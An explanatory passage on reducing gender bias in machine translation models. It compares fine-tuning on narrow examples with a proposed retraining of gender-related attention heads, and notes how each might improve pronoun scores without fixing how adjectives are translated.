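Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, costs less, but a model may learn only the pattern in those examples, as Zahraei and Emami's model did with the pronoun "one". To teach a model to handle adjectives, a developer would need examples for both looks and character, including some where gender is unclear and some where it is known. Without the examples where gender is known, the model might learn to write neutral forms even for people whose gender the text states.

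Manna and colleagues suggest, but haven't tried, retraining only the attention heads that handle gender, which would leave most of the model unchanged. Since those heads help the model follow "she", a careless change could make it worse at translating sentences about women. If "pretty" affects gender through other parts of the model, retraining these heads might improve the scores for pronouns without changing how the model translates "I am pretty".
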